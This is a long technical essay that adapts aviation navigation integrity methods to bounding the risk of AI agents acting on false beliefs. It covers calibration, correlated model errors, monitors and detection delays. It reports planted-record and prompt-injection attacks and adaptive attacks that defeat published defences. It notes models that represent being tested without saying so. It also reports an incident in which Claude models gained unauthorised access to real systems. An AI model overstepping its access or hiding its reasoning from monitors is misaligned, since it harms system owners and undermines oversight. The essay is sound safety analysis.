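| Stop if the leading worlds have similar scores | 19.2% | 48.1% | 32.7% | 0 |
| SafeCommit without probes | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% | 0 |
| SafeCommit with up to two probes | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% | 0.55 |

A single random check reduced unsafe actions from 41.2% to 4.8%, which was most of the improvement. SafeCommit roughly halved the remaining risk and needed slightly fewer checks. The simulator's probes always gave correct answers, so they could never rule out the true world, whereas a real query might.

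The version without probes also shows the effect of selection. It acted in only 47.2% of all episodes and took an unsafe action in 2.5% of all episodes, so about 5.3% of its actions were unsafe, slightly more than the permitted 5%. This does not contradict the guarantee, which covers only the rate over all episodes.

SafeCommit's rate of unsafe actions also varied with the type of bad record. Unsafe actions occurred in 1.2% of episodes with outdated or contradictory records, 3.5% with wrong permissions and 3.9% with planted records. All four rates are within the 5% limit, but the highest is more than three times the lowest, which an average would not show. Lowering the permitted risk to 1% reduced the overall rate to 0.6%.

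The experiment's 2,000 calibration cases can support a risk no lower than 1 in 2,001. When there are too few cases for the requested risk, the published formula uses the largest past score, so it would still produce a finite threshold if someone requested a risk of 1 in 10 million. The real probability of excluding the true world could then be about 5,000 times the requested risk.

### The world that nobody proposed

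Calibration can't restore a world that was never on the list. Akewar and Ranjan therefore add a term *β*, the probability that the controller fails to propose the true world:

P(unsafe action) ≤ *β* + (1 − *β*)*α* ≤ *α* + *β*

They tested this by deliberately leaving out the true world in some episodes.

| True world left out | Unsafe actions | Limit, *α* + *β* |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6% | 5.0% |
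| 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| 5.0% | 6.2% | 10.0% |
| 10.1% | 10.1% | 15.1% |

The controller acted in every episode. It did not become more cautious when the true world was missing, because an action could still be safe in all the remaining worlds.

This could have happened in the PocketOS deletion, where the storage volume belonged to the live database. If every world on the list had the volume in the staging environment, a controller like SafeCommit would have certified the deletion. Checks that only distinguished between those worlds would not have revealed the mistake.

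In the protection level equation, *β* would belong in *U*, the total probability of faults that the receiver doesn't monitor. If *β* is larger than the permitted risk, no threshold can make up for it. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that *β* is below 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million audited cases in which the true world was always on the list. Someone other than the agent would also have to establish what the true world was in each case. Akewar and Ranjan allow a language model to help propose the worlds. If the same model also proposes the action, one misunderstanding could lead it both to propose the deletion and to leave the true world off the list.

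## Which assumptions fail for learned representations?

A second language model could list the possible worlds, so that one misunderstanding would no longer shape both the action and the list. This helps only if the two models make different mistakes. The protection level equation relies on the same assumption about satellites, and on a complete list of faults. Three more assumptions are so natural in navigation that they are left implicit in the equation: that a measurement always means the same thing, that its error is unrelated to the pilot's plans, and that nobody is trying to deceive the receiver.

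### Independent errors

GPS satellites fail almost independently of one another. Inside GNSS's *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact*, an article about false correction messages, counts nine GPS faults between 2008 and 2025, no two of them at the same time. The largest error was 448 m, but the second-largest error among the satellites at any moment never exceeded 5.64 m. A receiver that leaves out the faulty satellite therefore still has good ones.

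Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) showed that separately written programs are less independent than assumed. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reported that the experiment's 27 versions were each extremely reliable but failed together far more often than expected. Running several versions is attracting renewed interest because language models make extra versions cheap to produce, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

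Language models also tend to make the same mistakes, so choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

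Numerical estimates are closer to what a receiver combines. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough estimates of quantities by 15 small models. Across questions, the average errors of two models correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures that give extreme quantities less influence. Repeated answers from the same model varied almost independently around that model's average. Averaging repeated answers therefore reduces the random variation but not the error that the models share.

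In the example with four instruments, a correlation of 0.65 would raise the standard deviation of the mean from 0.5 to 0.86 m. A designer who assumed independence would still publish a protection level of 3.0 m, but the error from ordinary noise alone would exceed it about 4 times in 10,000, which is 4,000 times the permitted risk.

### What agreement between models is worth

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two models both accept a false claim:

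P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] √[*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' error rates on false claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If the error rates are 10% and 5%, independent models would both be wrong on 0.5% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.3, which is close to what Gorbett and colleagues measured, both would be wrong on 2.5%.

The correlation matters more as errors become rarer. Two independent models that are each wrong once in 10,000 cases would both be wrong once in 100 million. With the same correlation of 0.3, they would both be wrong about 3 times in 100,000, which is 3,000 times as often. Nobody knows whether the correlation would stay the same at such low error rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments cannot establish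 independence at those rates.

Larger panels help surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts *k* correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

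The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of models with this correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) similarly reports that 21 model configurations that checked product data for online shops were worth about 2.6 votes.

All nine of Kohli's models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 90.9% of these unanimous answers were right. Unanimous answers from independent models with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a minority answer was not necessarily wrong. But the human annotators' equivalent figure was 5.79 votes, so ambiguity probably doesn't explain most of the result.

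A majority vote can do worse than the best model in the panel. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one. Similarly, a receiver with four instruments cannot identify the sound one when the three faulty ones agree with each other.

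### Why pairwise correlations are not enough

Advanced RAIM needs a probability for every combination of faults, and these can't be calculated from correlations between pairs alone. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are independent. The chance that all three are wrong could still be anywhere from zero, if the number of wrong models is always even, to 25%, if it is always odd.

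In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the true rate is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. Some of these shared failures may also come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make every model look wrong. However, Chen found a similar rate, 7.9%, on programming tasks, where running the code checks the answer.

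Adding voters cannot remove a shared error. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the error rate that remains however many models vote on a yes-or-no question. In the notation of the protection level equation, it is:

remaining error = *Q*(*Q*⁻¹(*e*) / √*r*)

Each model is wrong with probability *e*, which happens when its value on a hidden Gaussian scale falls below a cutoff, and *r* is the correlation between models' values on that scale. Chen measured *r* at 0.78 on the mathematics problems. At that correlation, if each model is wrong 10% of the time, voting among an unlimited number of models reduces the error rate only to 7.3%. Reaching an error rate of 1 in 10 million would require *r* to be about 0.06 or less. Chen's result suggests that even these estimates are too optimistic, because they come from the same kind of statistical model that predicted too few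 shared failures.

### How far diversity and consistency checks help

The usual remedy for correlated errors is to combine models from different families. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models on five sets of claims. With one method of reading the models' answers, pairing across families rather than within them lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. At these error rates, each model's accuracy matters about as much as the correlation, so a more diverse partner is no improvement if it is also less accurate.

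Engineers can also adjust the voting rule. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a model of shared errors to the votes of 28 language models, then chooses how many approvals to require based on how bad it would be to wrongly accept or wrongly reject something. A company could use this to require more approvals for a deletion than for a backup, but even a unanimous vote would still let through any error that all the models make.

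Another remedy is to look for contradictions. An engineer could ask each model separately about the claims "some service depends on this database" and "no service depends on this database". Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, and the engineer can detect it without knowing which claim is true. In the worst case in the experiment by Gorbett and colleagues, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Contradictions alone were enough to show that at least 11% were false.

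This check resembles a receiver's comparison of its partial solutions, but a protection level needs an upper limit on the shared error, and this check gives only a lower one. If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers contain no contradiction. Without labels, the only upper limit is the rate at which the models accept the same claim, because everything they agree on could be false.

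Evidence that doesn't come from a language model, such as the cloud provider's record of connected services, is a better match for the second satellite constellation.

### A complete list of faults

A receiver's fault list can be complete even though engineers don't know every way a satellite can fail. The receiver uses each satellite only through a measured range. A drifting clock, a bad orbit and a failure nobody has seen before all add an unknown number of metres to that range, so the single hypothesis "this satellite is faulty" covers them all.

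An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good puts the chance that the next case has a new cause at roughly the number of causes seen exactly once divided by the number of cases. Two of the eight GPS faults listed earlier have causes that appear only once, the clock jump of June 2009 and the faulty data of January 2023. By this crude estimate, the next fault has about a 25% chance of having a new cause. Even if it did, the receiver would need no new hypothesis to monitor for it.

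A learned world model may lack a variable that matters, in which case there is no faulty measurement to exclude. Satellite navigation receivers would have the same problem if their equations left out the error in the receiver's own clock. A clock error of one microsecond adds 300 m to every measured range, and much of that would appear as an error in height because all the satellites are above the aircraft. Designers knew from physics to include the clock error, but no theory lists everything that could make a database deletion harmful.

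Wang and colleagues sort the failures of world models into six stages: collecting data, representing the present state, predicting the future, planning, acting, and learning from the result. In their hypothetical example, a robot's world model loses track of an obstacle that has moved out of view. The model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and a delay in carrying out the command leaves too little time to stop. The missing obstacle affects three later stages, so multiplying the stages' failure probabilities as if they were independent would greatly underestimate the chance that they fail together.

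Wang and colleagues also describe systems in which one network both predicts the future and chooses or evaluates actions. This can create a common-mode fault, because the part that should catch a mistake may have the same flaw that caused it.

Missing or wrong facts about test environments have figured in real incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running in a third party's security test, where a configuration error had given them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these and a similar incident to a failure of operational security, to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A wrong belief was at most part of the cause. But a fault list for the test would have needed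 to include an unintended internet connection, which the people who set up the test had evidently not noticed.

The best available remedy is to estimate the risk from causes missing from the list and add it to the unmonitored risk *U*. Suppose a company has records of 200 harmful actions by its agents, and 30 of the causes appear only once. The next harmful action then has about a 15% chance of having a new cause. If agents cause harm once in 10,000 actions, unlisted causes lead to harm about 1.5 times in 100,000 actions, which is 150 times a risk budget of 1 in 10 million. The estimate assumes that the next harmful action comes from the same mix of situations as the recorded ones, so it is least reliable when an agent receives new tools or permissions.

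### Measurements with a fixed meaning

A satellite range is a distance in metres along a known line, and its meaning does not change over time. A neural network represents its situation with activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, which have no fixed unit. In many networks, an engineer could double every number that a layer passes on and halve the weights that receive them without changing the output. An error limit of 0.5 on those numbers would then have to become 1.0 to remain equally strict. Retraining can change the numbers in much more complicated ways.

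There is some evidence that the meaning of learned representations is stable. Kim, Garg and colleagues point to work showing that researchers can translate one model's representations into another's. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that models reuse the functions of individual neurons after further training on a narrow task. An engineer might therefore be able to carry a measurement over to an updated model. But similar representations may also be one reason why different models make the same mistakes, so the same evidence counts against the assumption that their errors are independent.

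A more serious problem is that a network can predict well without a coherent model of the world. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The turns they generated were almost always legal, but the street map implied by those turns contained streets that do not exist. When detours affected about 1% of the turns, the success rate of one network fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. In 2025, Vafa and other colleagues trained a network that accurately predicted the orbits of planets. When they adapted it to predict the forces between the bodies, its outputs implied a wrong law of gravity, which changed with the sample of solar systems.

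Satellite navigation uses the same equations at every position, so a test at one airport is also evidence about the equations used at another. If a network has learned a separate rule of thumb for each type of route, success on ordinary routes is little evidence about detours. Past accuracy can still support an average error rate for familiar cases, but not a bound that assumes the network has learned the right structure.

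Vafa and colleagues tested whether a neural network had a coherent map of New York by checking whether it allowed the same onward journeys after different routes to the same street corner. A similar test for the storage agent would describe the same database through its query log and through its network connections, and check whether the agent predicts the same consequences of deleting it. Both tests require someone to know which descriptions refer to the same state. A street map provides this for New York, but few companies have a complete map of how their systems depend on each other.

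After each retraining, engineers would have to repeat these tests and rebuild the error record. A company that replaces its model every three months might collect the 1,250 comparable cases needed to support a risk bound of 0.24%, but it could not collect the 30 million needed for a bound of 1 in 10 million.

### Reading beliefs from internal activity

An agent's written reasoning may leave out a doubt present in its activations. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Monitors that read only text may therefore miss more of what leads to an action. Reading the activations directly might also put a yes-or-no belief on a graded scale, since an activation can favour "unused" slightly or strongly.

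The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the activations whether a claim is true. Gorbett and colleagues compared probes with the models' text answers. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 13.3% with the text and 9.1% with the probes. The probes were more accurate, but their errors were just as correlated (0.28, compared with 0.25 for the text). They also trained a detector to find these shared errors. When both models had accepted a false claim and a true one, the detector ranked the false claim above the true one 82% of the time on familiar sets of claims. On unfamiliar sets this fell to 64–66%; guessing would give 50%.

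Newer tools translate activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but did not write this in its output.

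Reconstruction error is a weaker check than the residuals in a receiver, although the two look similar. Training rewards a description for helping the second model reconstruct the activation, but does not explicitly reward it for being faithful, so a description could pass the test and still mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their case studies with other methods. Another tool, which lists the concepts present in a model's middle layers, also needs a filter to remove spurious words (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*).

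Researchers disagree about how readable networks will become. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In newer image-recognition architectures, 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. But a neuron with a clear meaning may still be an inaccurate detector. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

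Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team has shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announced a similar shift at Google DeepMind. Anthropic already runs monitors that build on translating activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An aviation monitor is a primary line of defence, so beliefs read from activations cannot yet serve that purpose.

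In the notation of navigation, even a perfect reading of an agent's belief gives only the estimate *x̂*, whereas the protection level must bound the error *x* − *x̂*. If the agent firmly represents a live database as unused, a perfect reading will show "unused". The reading helps only when the activations contain a doubt that the agent did not express in its text. Suppose they contain such a doubt for only half of the live databases that look unused. Finding no doubt would then reduce the risk of deleting a live database from 2% to about 1%, which is still about four times the 0.24% limit.

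### Errors unrelated to the choice of action

A planner tends to select plans that its model overestimates, because the plan with the highest prediction is likely to be good, overestimated or both. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. The drift of a GPS clock, by contrast, does not depend on where a pilot wants to land.

For example, suppose an agent can choose between several ways to reduce a storage bill. Their true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of $50. The world model's estimates add independent errors with a standard deviation of $100, and each estimate is correct on average. If both follow Gaussian distributions, the winner looks like this:

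| Plans compared | Average estimate for the chosen plan | Average true value | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 3 | $95 | $19 | $76 |
| 10 | $172 | $34 | $138 |
| 100 | $280 | $56 | $224 |

Comparing more plans still leads to better choices, but it makes the estimate for the selected plan more misleading. An engineer who measured the model's errors on randomly chosen plans would find no bias.

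Smith and Winkler propose shrinking every estimate towards the typical value for such plans. Here the true values account for 50²/(50² + 100²), or 20%, of the variance in the estimates, so this means multiplying each estimate by 0.2. The plan with the highest estimate out of ten then has an average estimate of $34, which matches its average true value.

The correction depends on knowing how large the error is for each plan. Suppose ten plans are all worthless. The estimates for nine of them have a standard deviation of $20, but the tenth plan is unfamiliar and its estimate has a standard deviation of $300. The planner will choose the unfamiliar plan about 46% of the time, and when it does, the predicted gain will average about $260. If an engineer assumes the same error for every plan, the correction will be far too small for the unfamiliar plan, which the planner chooses most often.

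Another remedy is to have a second model evaluate the winner of the ten plans. If its errors are independent of the first model's, its average estimate will be the correct $34. If the errors instead have the 0.65 correlation found for numerical estimates, the second model will repeat 65% of the first model's overestimate, and its average estimate will be about $124.

A designer can also require a bound that holds for every plan at once. With 100 plans and a total risk of 1 in 10 million, each plan's bound may fail only once in a billion cases. For Gaussian errors, this widens the bound only slightly, from 5.33 to 6.11 standard deviations. For the heavy-tailed Student-t distribution used earlier, it widens the bound from 62 to nearly 200.

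This calculation requires the number of plans, which may be impossible to count because a language model can write a new plan at every attempt. Some agents train on a world model's predictions and then act without using the model. Wang and colleagues point out that such an agent can retain the world model's biases. Training has, in effect, already compared an enormous number of behaviours and favoured those that the model overestimated, so checking only the plans the agent considers when it acts would miss most of the selection.

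### No adversary

A fault prior describes accidental faults, but an attacker can choose the most damaging error and moment. An attacker can also shift several measurements together so that they agree on a false position, and no comparison between them would reveal the error.

The Inside GNSS article describes an attack on the correction messages that WAAS and similar systems broadcast. These messages include the figures that determine the protection level as well as corrections to each satellite's range. An attacker who imitates the broadcast can therefore move the aircraft's calculated position and report that the uncertainty is small. The attacker can also control which satellites the receiver uses, creating a geometry that magnifies the errors. In simulations, the position error could reach 32 km with the older type of correction message and 6 km with the newer one. The false signal does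 not have to overpower a genuine one. It can also shift the position without changing the aircraft's calculated speed, so comparing that speed with another instrument's would not reveal the shift.

The proposed defence uses the record of ordinary GPS errors. No two GPS satellites have had large errors at once in 18 years, so genuine messages should never contain large corrections for two of them. A receiver that gets such messages would stop using that source of corrections. It would also exclude any satellite with a correction of more than 30 m. These rules would limit the position error to between 300 and 1,500 m for the older messages and between 150 and 750 m for the newer ones. Those limits are far below 32 km, but an LPV-200 approach tolerates only 40 m horizontally and 35 m vertically.

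Comparing the corrected position with one from Advanced RAIM gives a tighter limit, because Advanced RAIM does not use the correction messages. Cryptographic authentication, which would let a receiver confirm who sent a message, is the best defence, but standardising and installing it will probably take several more years.

Attackers can also craft inputs to mislead learned models. An email or web page might contain hidden instructions, or an inventory note might falsely describe a live database as an old copy. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of text that made open language models comply with harmful requests, and the same strings often worked on commercial models. One planted text can therefore mislead both an agent and the model that checks it, much as false corrections can shift several ranges together.

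Average test results are a poor guide to the risk from attackers. A model might fail on only one in a billion random inputs, but an attacker who finds such an input can use it every time. If 1 in 10,000 of an agent's inputs comes from an attacker, and half of those attacks succeed, the risk is 5 in 100,000, or 500 times a budget of 1 in 10 million. Attackers can also adapt to defences. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models with attacks adapted to each one. In the original evaluations, attackers had success rates near zero against most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

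The best available remedy for agents, as for receivers, is to use evidence that the attacker cannot alter. A system could require confirmation from the cloud provider before any deletion and give no weight to claims in emails or web pages. It could also authenticate entries in the company's inventory to show that they came from the infrastructure team, but an honest colleague could still mistakenly describe a live database as a leftover from an old migration.

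## How quickly must an agent be warned that its belief is wrong?

An agent can ask the cloud provider which services use a database, but the answer protects the data only if it arrives before the agent runs the delete command. Aviation sets a similar deadline, called the time-to-alert, for every phase of flight.

### Where aviation's deadlines come from

The deadline gets shorter as the aircraft gets closer to the ground. Guidance from ICAO gives these limits:

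| Phase of flight | Horizontal alert limit | Longest time-to-alert |
|---|---|---|
| Over the ocean | 7.4 km | 5 minutes |
| Near an airport | 1.85 km | 15 seconds |
| Approach without vertical guidance | 556 m | 10 seconds |
| Approach with vertical guidance | 40 m | 6 seconds |

An aircraft flying at 70 m/s down a typical 3° slope descends about 22 m in 6 seconds, more than a third of the 60 m decision height on an LPV-200 approach. GPS's own alerts arrive within 8 to 10 seconds. According to the FAA's *Phase II of the GNSS Evolutionary Architecture Study* (2010), that is fast enough for cruising and for approaches without vertical guidance, but too slow for LPV-200.

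The instrument landing system, which guides aircraft with radio beams from the ground, has similar limits. The Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority's *Part 10A Aeronautical Telecommunications Radio Navigational Aids* (2024) allows a faulty vertical-guidance beam to transmit for at most 6 seconds in the least demanding category of landing and 2 seconds in the others. The beam must also shut down if its monitor fails. An agent likewise needs to stop if its monitor fails, because otherwise a crashed monitor would look like one that had found nothing wrong.

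### How the six seconds are divided

In ICAO's *DFMC SBAS SARPs* (2018), a set of proposed standards, the time-to-alert ends when the equipment gives the alert, so the six seconds do not include the crew's response time.

EGNOS, the European counterpart of WAAS, allots 5.2 seconds to its own network and 0.8 seconds to the aircraft's receiver and display. In *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS*, Renazé, Bourga and colleagues divided the network's share into stages and looked for ways to shorten them. The table gives the longest time for each stage. The current processing figure is what remains after subtracting the other stages' times.

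| Stage | Now | With the proposed changes |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next measurement | 1.0 s | 0.25 s |
| Moving data between stations and processing it | about 2.2 s | about 0.9 s |
| Waiting for the next message slot and sending the message | 2.0 s | 0.5 s |
| Receiver and display | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| Total | 6.0 s | about 2.5 s |

The stations measure once a second and the satellite sends one message a second, which accounts for half of the six seconds. Measuring and broadcasting four times as often would save more time than faster processing.

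The budget also assumes that the first measurement after an error appears will reveal it, which is realistic only for large errors. Suppose a monitor makes one check per second and is allowed one false alarm per million checks. With Gaussian noise, the alarm threshold is 4.75 standard deviations, and an error must be nearly 8 standard deviations for a single check to catch it 99.9% of the time. Smaller errors may take longer to detect, so the protection level must be wide enough to cover them in the meantime.

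### Why the crew needs an alternative

A warning makes an approach safe only because the crew has an alternative to continuing it. Under EASA's *AMC 20-28 Airworthiness Approval and Operational Criteria related to Area Navigation* (2012), a crew that gets a loss-of-integrity warning on the final descent must abandon the approach unless they can see the runway references they need. The aircraft then climbs away along a published route, which is called a missed approach or go-around. If the warning comes earlier, the crew may be able to continue without vertical guidance, descending only to a higher minimum altitude.

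The European regulator also requires preparation before take-off. The crew should make sure they could still navigate and land, at the destination or elsewhere, without the satellite approach. If the missed approach relies on ground beacons, those beacons and the equipment to receive them must be working.

ICAO treats a missed approach as a normal operation, because crews fly one whenever they reach the minimum altitude without seeing the runway. It therefore regards an interruption of the satellite service during an approach as a matter of efficiency rather than safety. An agent's designer can treat false alarms as a matter of efficiency only if stopping the agent is equally routine. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database of orders, for example, could leave some orders in the old copy and some in the new one.

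### The deadline for an agent

For an agent, a warning is in time if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to reach a safe state < time from the false belief to irreversible harm

In the database example, if no backup exists, the harm becomes irreversible when the delete command runs, so the check must come before it. In the PocketOS case, the deletion took nine seconds, so a monitor that reviewed the agent's log once a minute would probably have reported it afterwards.

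An agent can usually wait before it acts, whereas an aircraft on approach keeps descending while its equipment looks for a fault. A delete command, for example, can stay in a queue for an hour or a week, so the designer can often meet the deadline for a warning by delaying the action instead of speeding up the monitor.

Suppose the company keeps a separate backup for seven days, or 168 hours. If restoring it takes 30 hours (the length of the PocketOS outage) and the staff need two hours to decide, 136 hours remain for someone to notice the mistake. That is plenty if the company's website uses the database, because customers will complain within minutes. If the database is used only for a quarterly report, nobody may notice for three months, by which time the backup is gone. Whether the deletion can be reversed therefore depends on how soon someone notices the mistake as well as on the backup.

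A backup also doesn't undo everything. If the company makes one each night, a deletion in the evening could lose most of a day's orders, and customers cannot place new ones during the outage.

A better alternative is to block access to the database for 100 days before deleting it. Any service that depends on the data will fail and its owners will complain, but an engineer can restore access in minutes. At $240 a year, the extra storage costs about $66. On the earlier figures, immediate deletion would cost an average of $2,000 in lost data. The delay works only if it is longer than the interval between uses. A database that the company needs once a year for its tax return could go unused for the 100 days and be deleted while the company still needs it.

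### How long detection takes

Many false beliefs show up only as a slight change in a stream of noisy evidence. Noticing such a change as it happens is what statisticians call sequential detection. A standard method is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954.

Suppose a monitor measures how far the result of each of an agent's actions differs from the agent's prediction. The engineers scale this number, *x*, so that it averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1 when the agent's beliefs are right. They want to detect a false belief that would raise the average to 1. After each step *t*, CUSUM updates a running total:

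*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 0.5)

If the total starts at 0 and the next three numbers are 1.2, 0.3 and 1.9, it becomes 0.7, then 0.5, then 1.9. For Gaussian noise, the amount added at each step, *x* − 0.5, is the logarithm of how many times more likely the number *x* is if the belief is false than if it is true. While the belief is true, the total tends to fall by 0.5 per step, but it can't go below zero, so a long period without change doesn't hide a later one. Once the belief is false, the total rises by an average of 0.5 per step.

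The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. A threshold of ln(*A*) guarantees an average of at least *A* steps between false alarms, if the steps are independent. For a shift of *d* standard deviations, the average delay is therefore about:

delay ≈ ln(*A*) / (*d*²/2)

With one false alarm per million steps and a shift of one standard deviation, the delay is ln(1,000,000)/0.5 = 13.8/0.5, or about 28 steps. The threshold of 13.8 is slightly cautious. In practice, a threshold of about 12 would give the same false-alarm rate with a delay of about 24 steps.

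| Average steps between false alarms | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55 steps | 14 steps | 3 steps |
| 1 million | 111 steps | 28 steps | 7 steps |
| 1 billion | 166 steps | 41 steps | 10 steps |

For a shift of one standard deviation, making false alarms a thousand times rarer adds only 14 steps to the detection delay, but halving the shift quadruples the delay. Better evidence therefore shortens the delay much more than tolerating extra false alarms does.

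Even rare false alarms matter when a company runs many agents. If 1,000 agents each take a step every ten seconds, one false alarm per million steps means one about every three hours. EASA asks designers to minimise nuisance alerts so that flight crews will recognise and react to real ones. Engineers who supervise agents presumably need the same protection from false alarms.

These delays are averages, but a time-to-alert is a maximum, so a designer who wants late warnings to be rare has to plan for the slow cases. With the 28-step average, about one detection in twenty takes more than 47 steps, and one in a thousand takes nearly 80.

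### Test martingales

CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur, but it will eventually raise one if it runs long enough. A test martingale can limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. It works like a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that something is wrong. If nothing is wrong, the bets are fair, so the gambler's average wealth stays at $1. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that the chance of ever reaching $1 million is then at most one in a million. A monitor can therefore raise an alarm at $1 million.

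For example, suppose the results of an agent's commands contradict its predictions 10% of the time when its picture of the system is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. The gambler's wealth triples after each contradiction and is multiplied by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, after each correct prediction. If the agent's picture is right, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.7/0.9) = 1, so the bet is fair. If the picture is wrong from the start, the wealth grows by about 17% per command and takes about 90 commands to reach $1 million, but the PocketOS agent deleted the data with one command.

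A late change takes longer to detect because the gambler loses money before it happens. One solution is to reserve part of the original dollar for a new bet at every step. If the share for step *t* is 1/[*t*(*t* + 1)], the shares add up to the whole dollar. For a shift of one standard deviation at step 1,000, the average delay is then about 55 steps instead of 28.

Many changes are harmless, such as a move between two types of database that the agent knows equally well. *WATCH* (2025), by Drew Prinster and colleagues, develops martingales that adapt to mild changes in the mix of cases but still raise an alarm when a change is likely to damage the model's performance.

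### When the truth arrives late or never

A monitor that relies on the outcomes of an agent's actions can't give a warning until those outcomes are known. Suppose an agent deletes ten databases a month, and the company learns after 90 days whether each deletion was a mistake. If the monitor needs 28 results to detect a problem, the agent takes about 85 days to make that many deletions, and the result of the last one arrives 90 days later. By then the agent has made about 58 deletions since the problem began.

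Navigation engineers face the same difficulty in flight. Yan and colleagues describe tests that instead use innovations, the gaps between each new measurement and the value the system predicted for it. An agent's monitor can similarly compare the results of the agent's commands with the results the agent predicted. It can also watch for disagreement between sources, or for a belief that keeps changing without new evidence.

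Such substitutes detect a false belief only if it leads to wrong predictions. An agent that believes a database is unused will predict no reads tomorrow. If only a quarterly report uses the data, that prediction will be right on nearly every day of the quarter. Until the report runs, the monitor receives the same data as it would if the belief were true, so no threshold can make it raise an alarm in time. The agent would need a different kind of measurement, such as checking which services have access.

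### The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. But the software kept reclassifying her and could not predict her path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

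IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the software could classify an object as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk. The correct belief was therefore unavailable to it, like a world that SafeCommit's controller never proposes. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) also reported that whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier movements to predict its path, and that after recognising an emergency, it waited one second before braking. Uber had introduced this delay because of concerns about false alarms.

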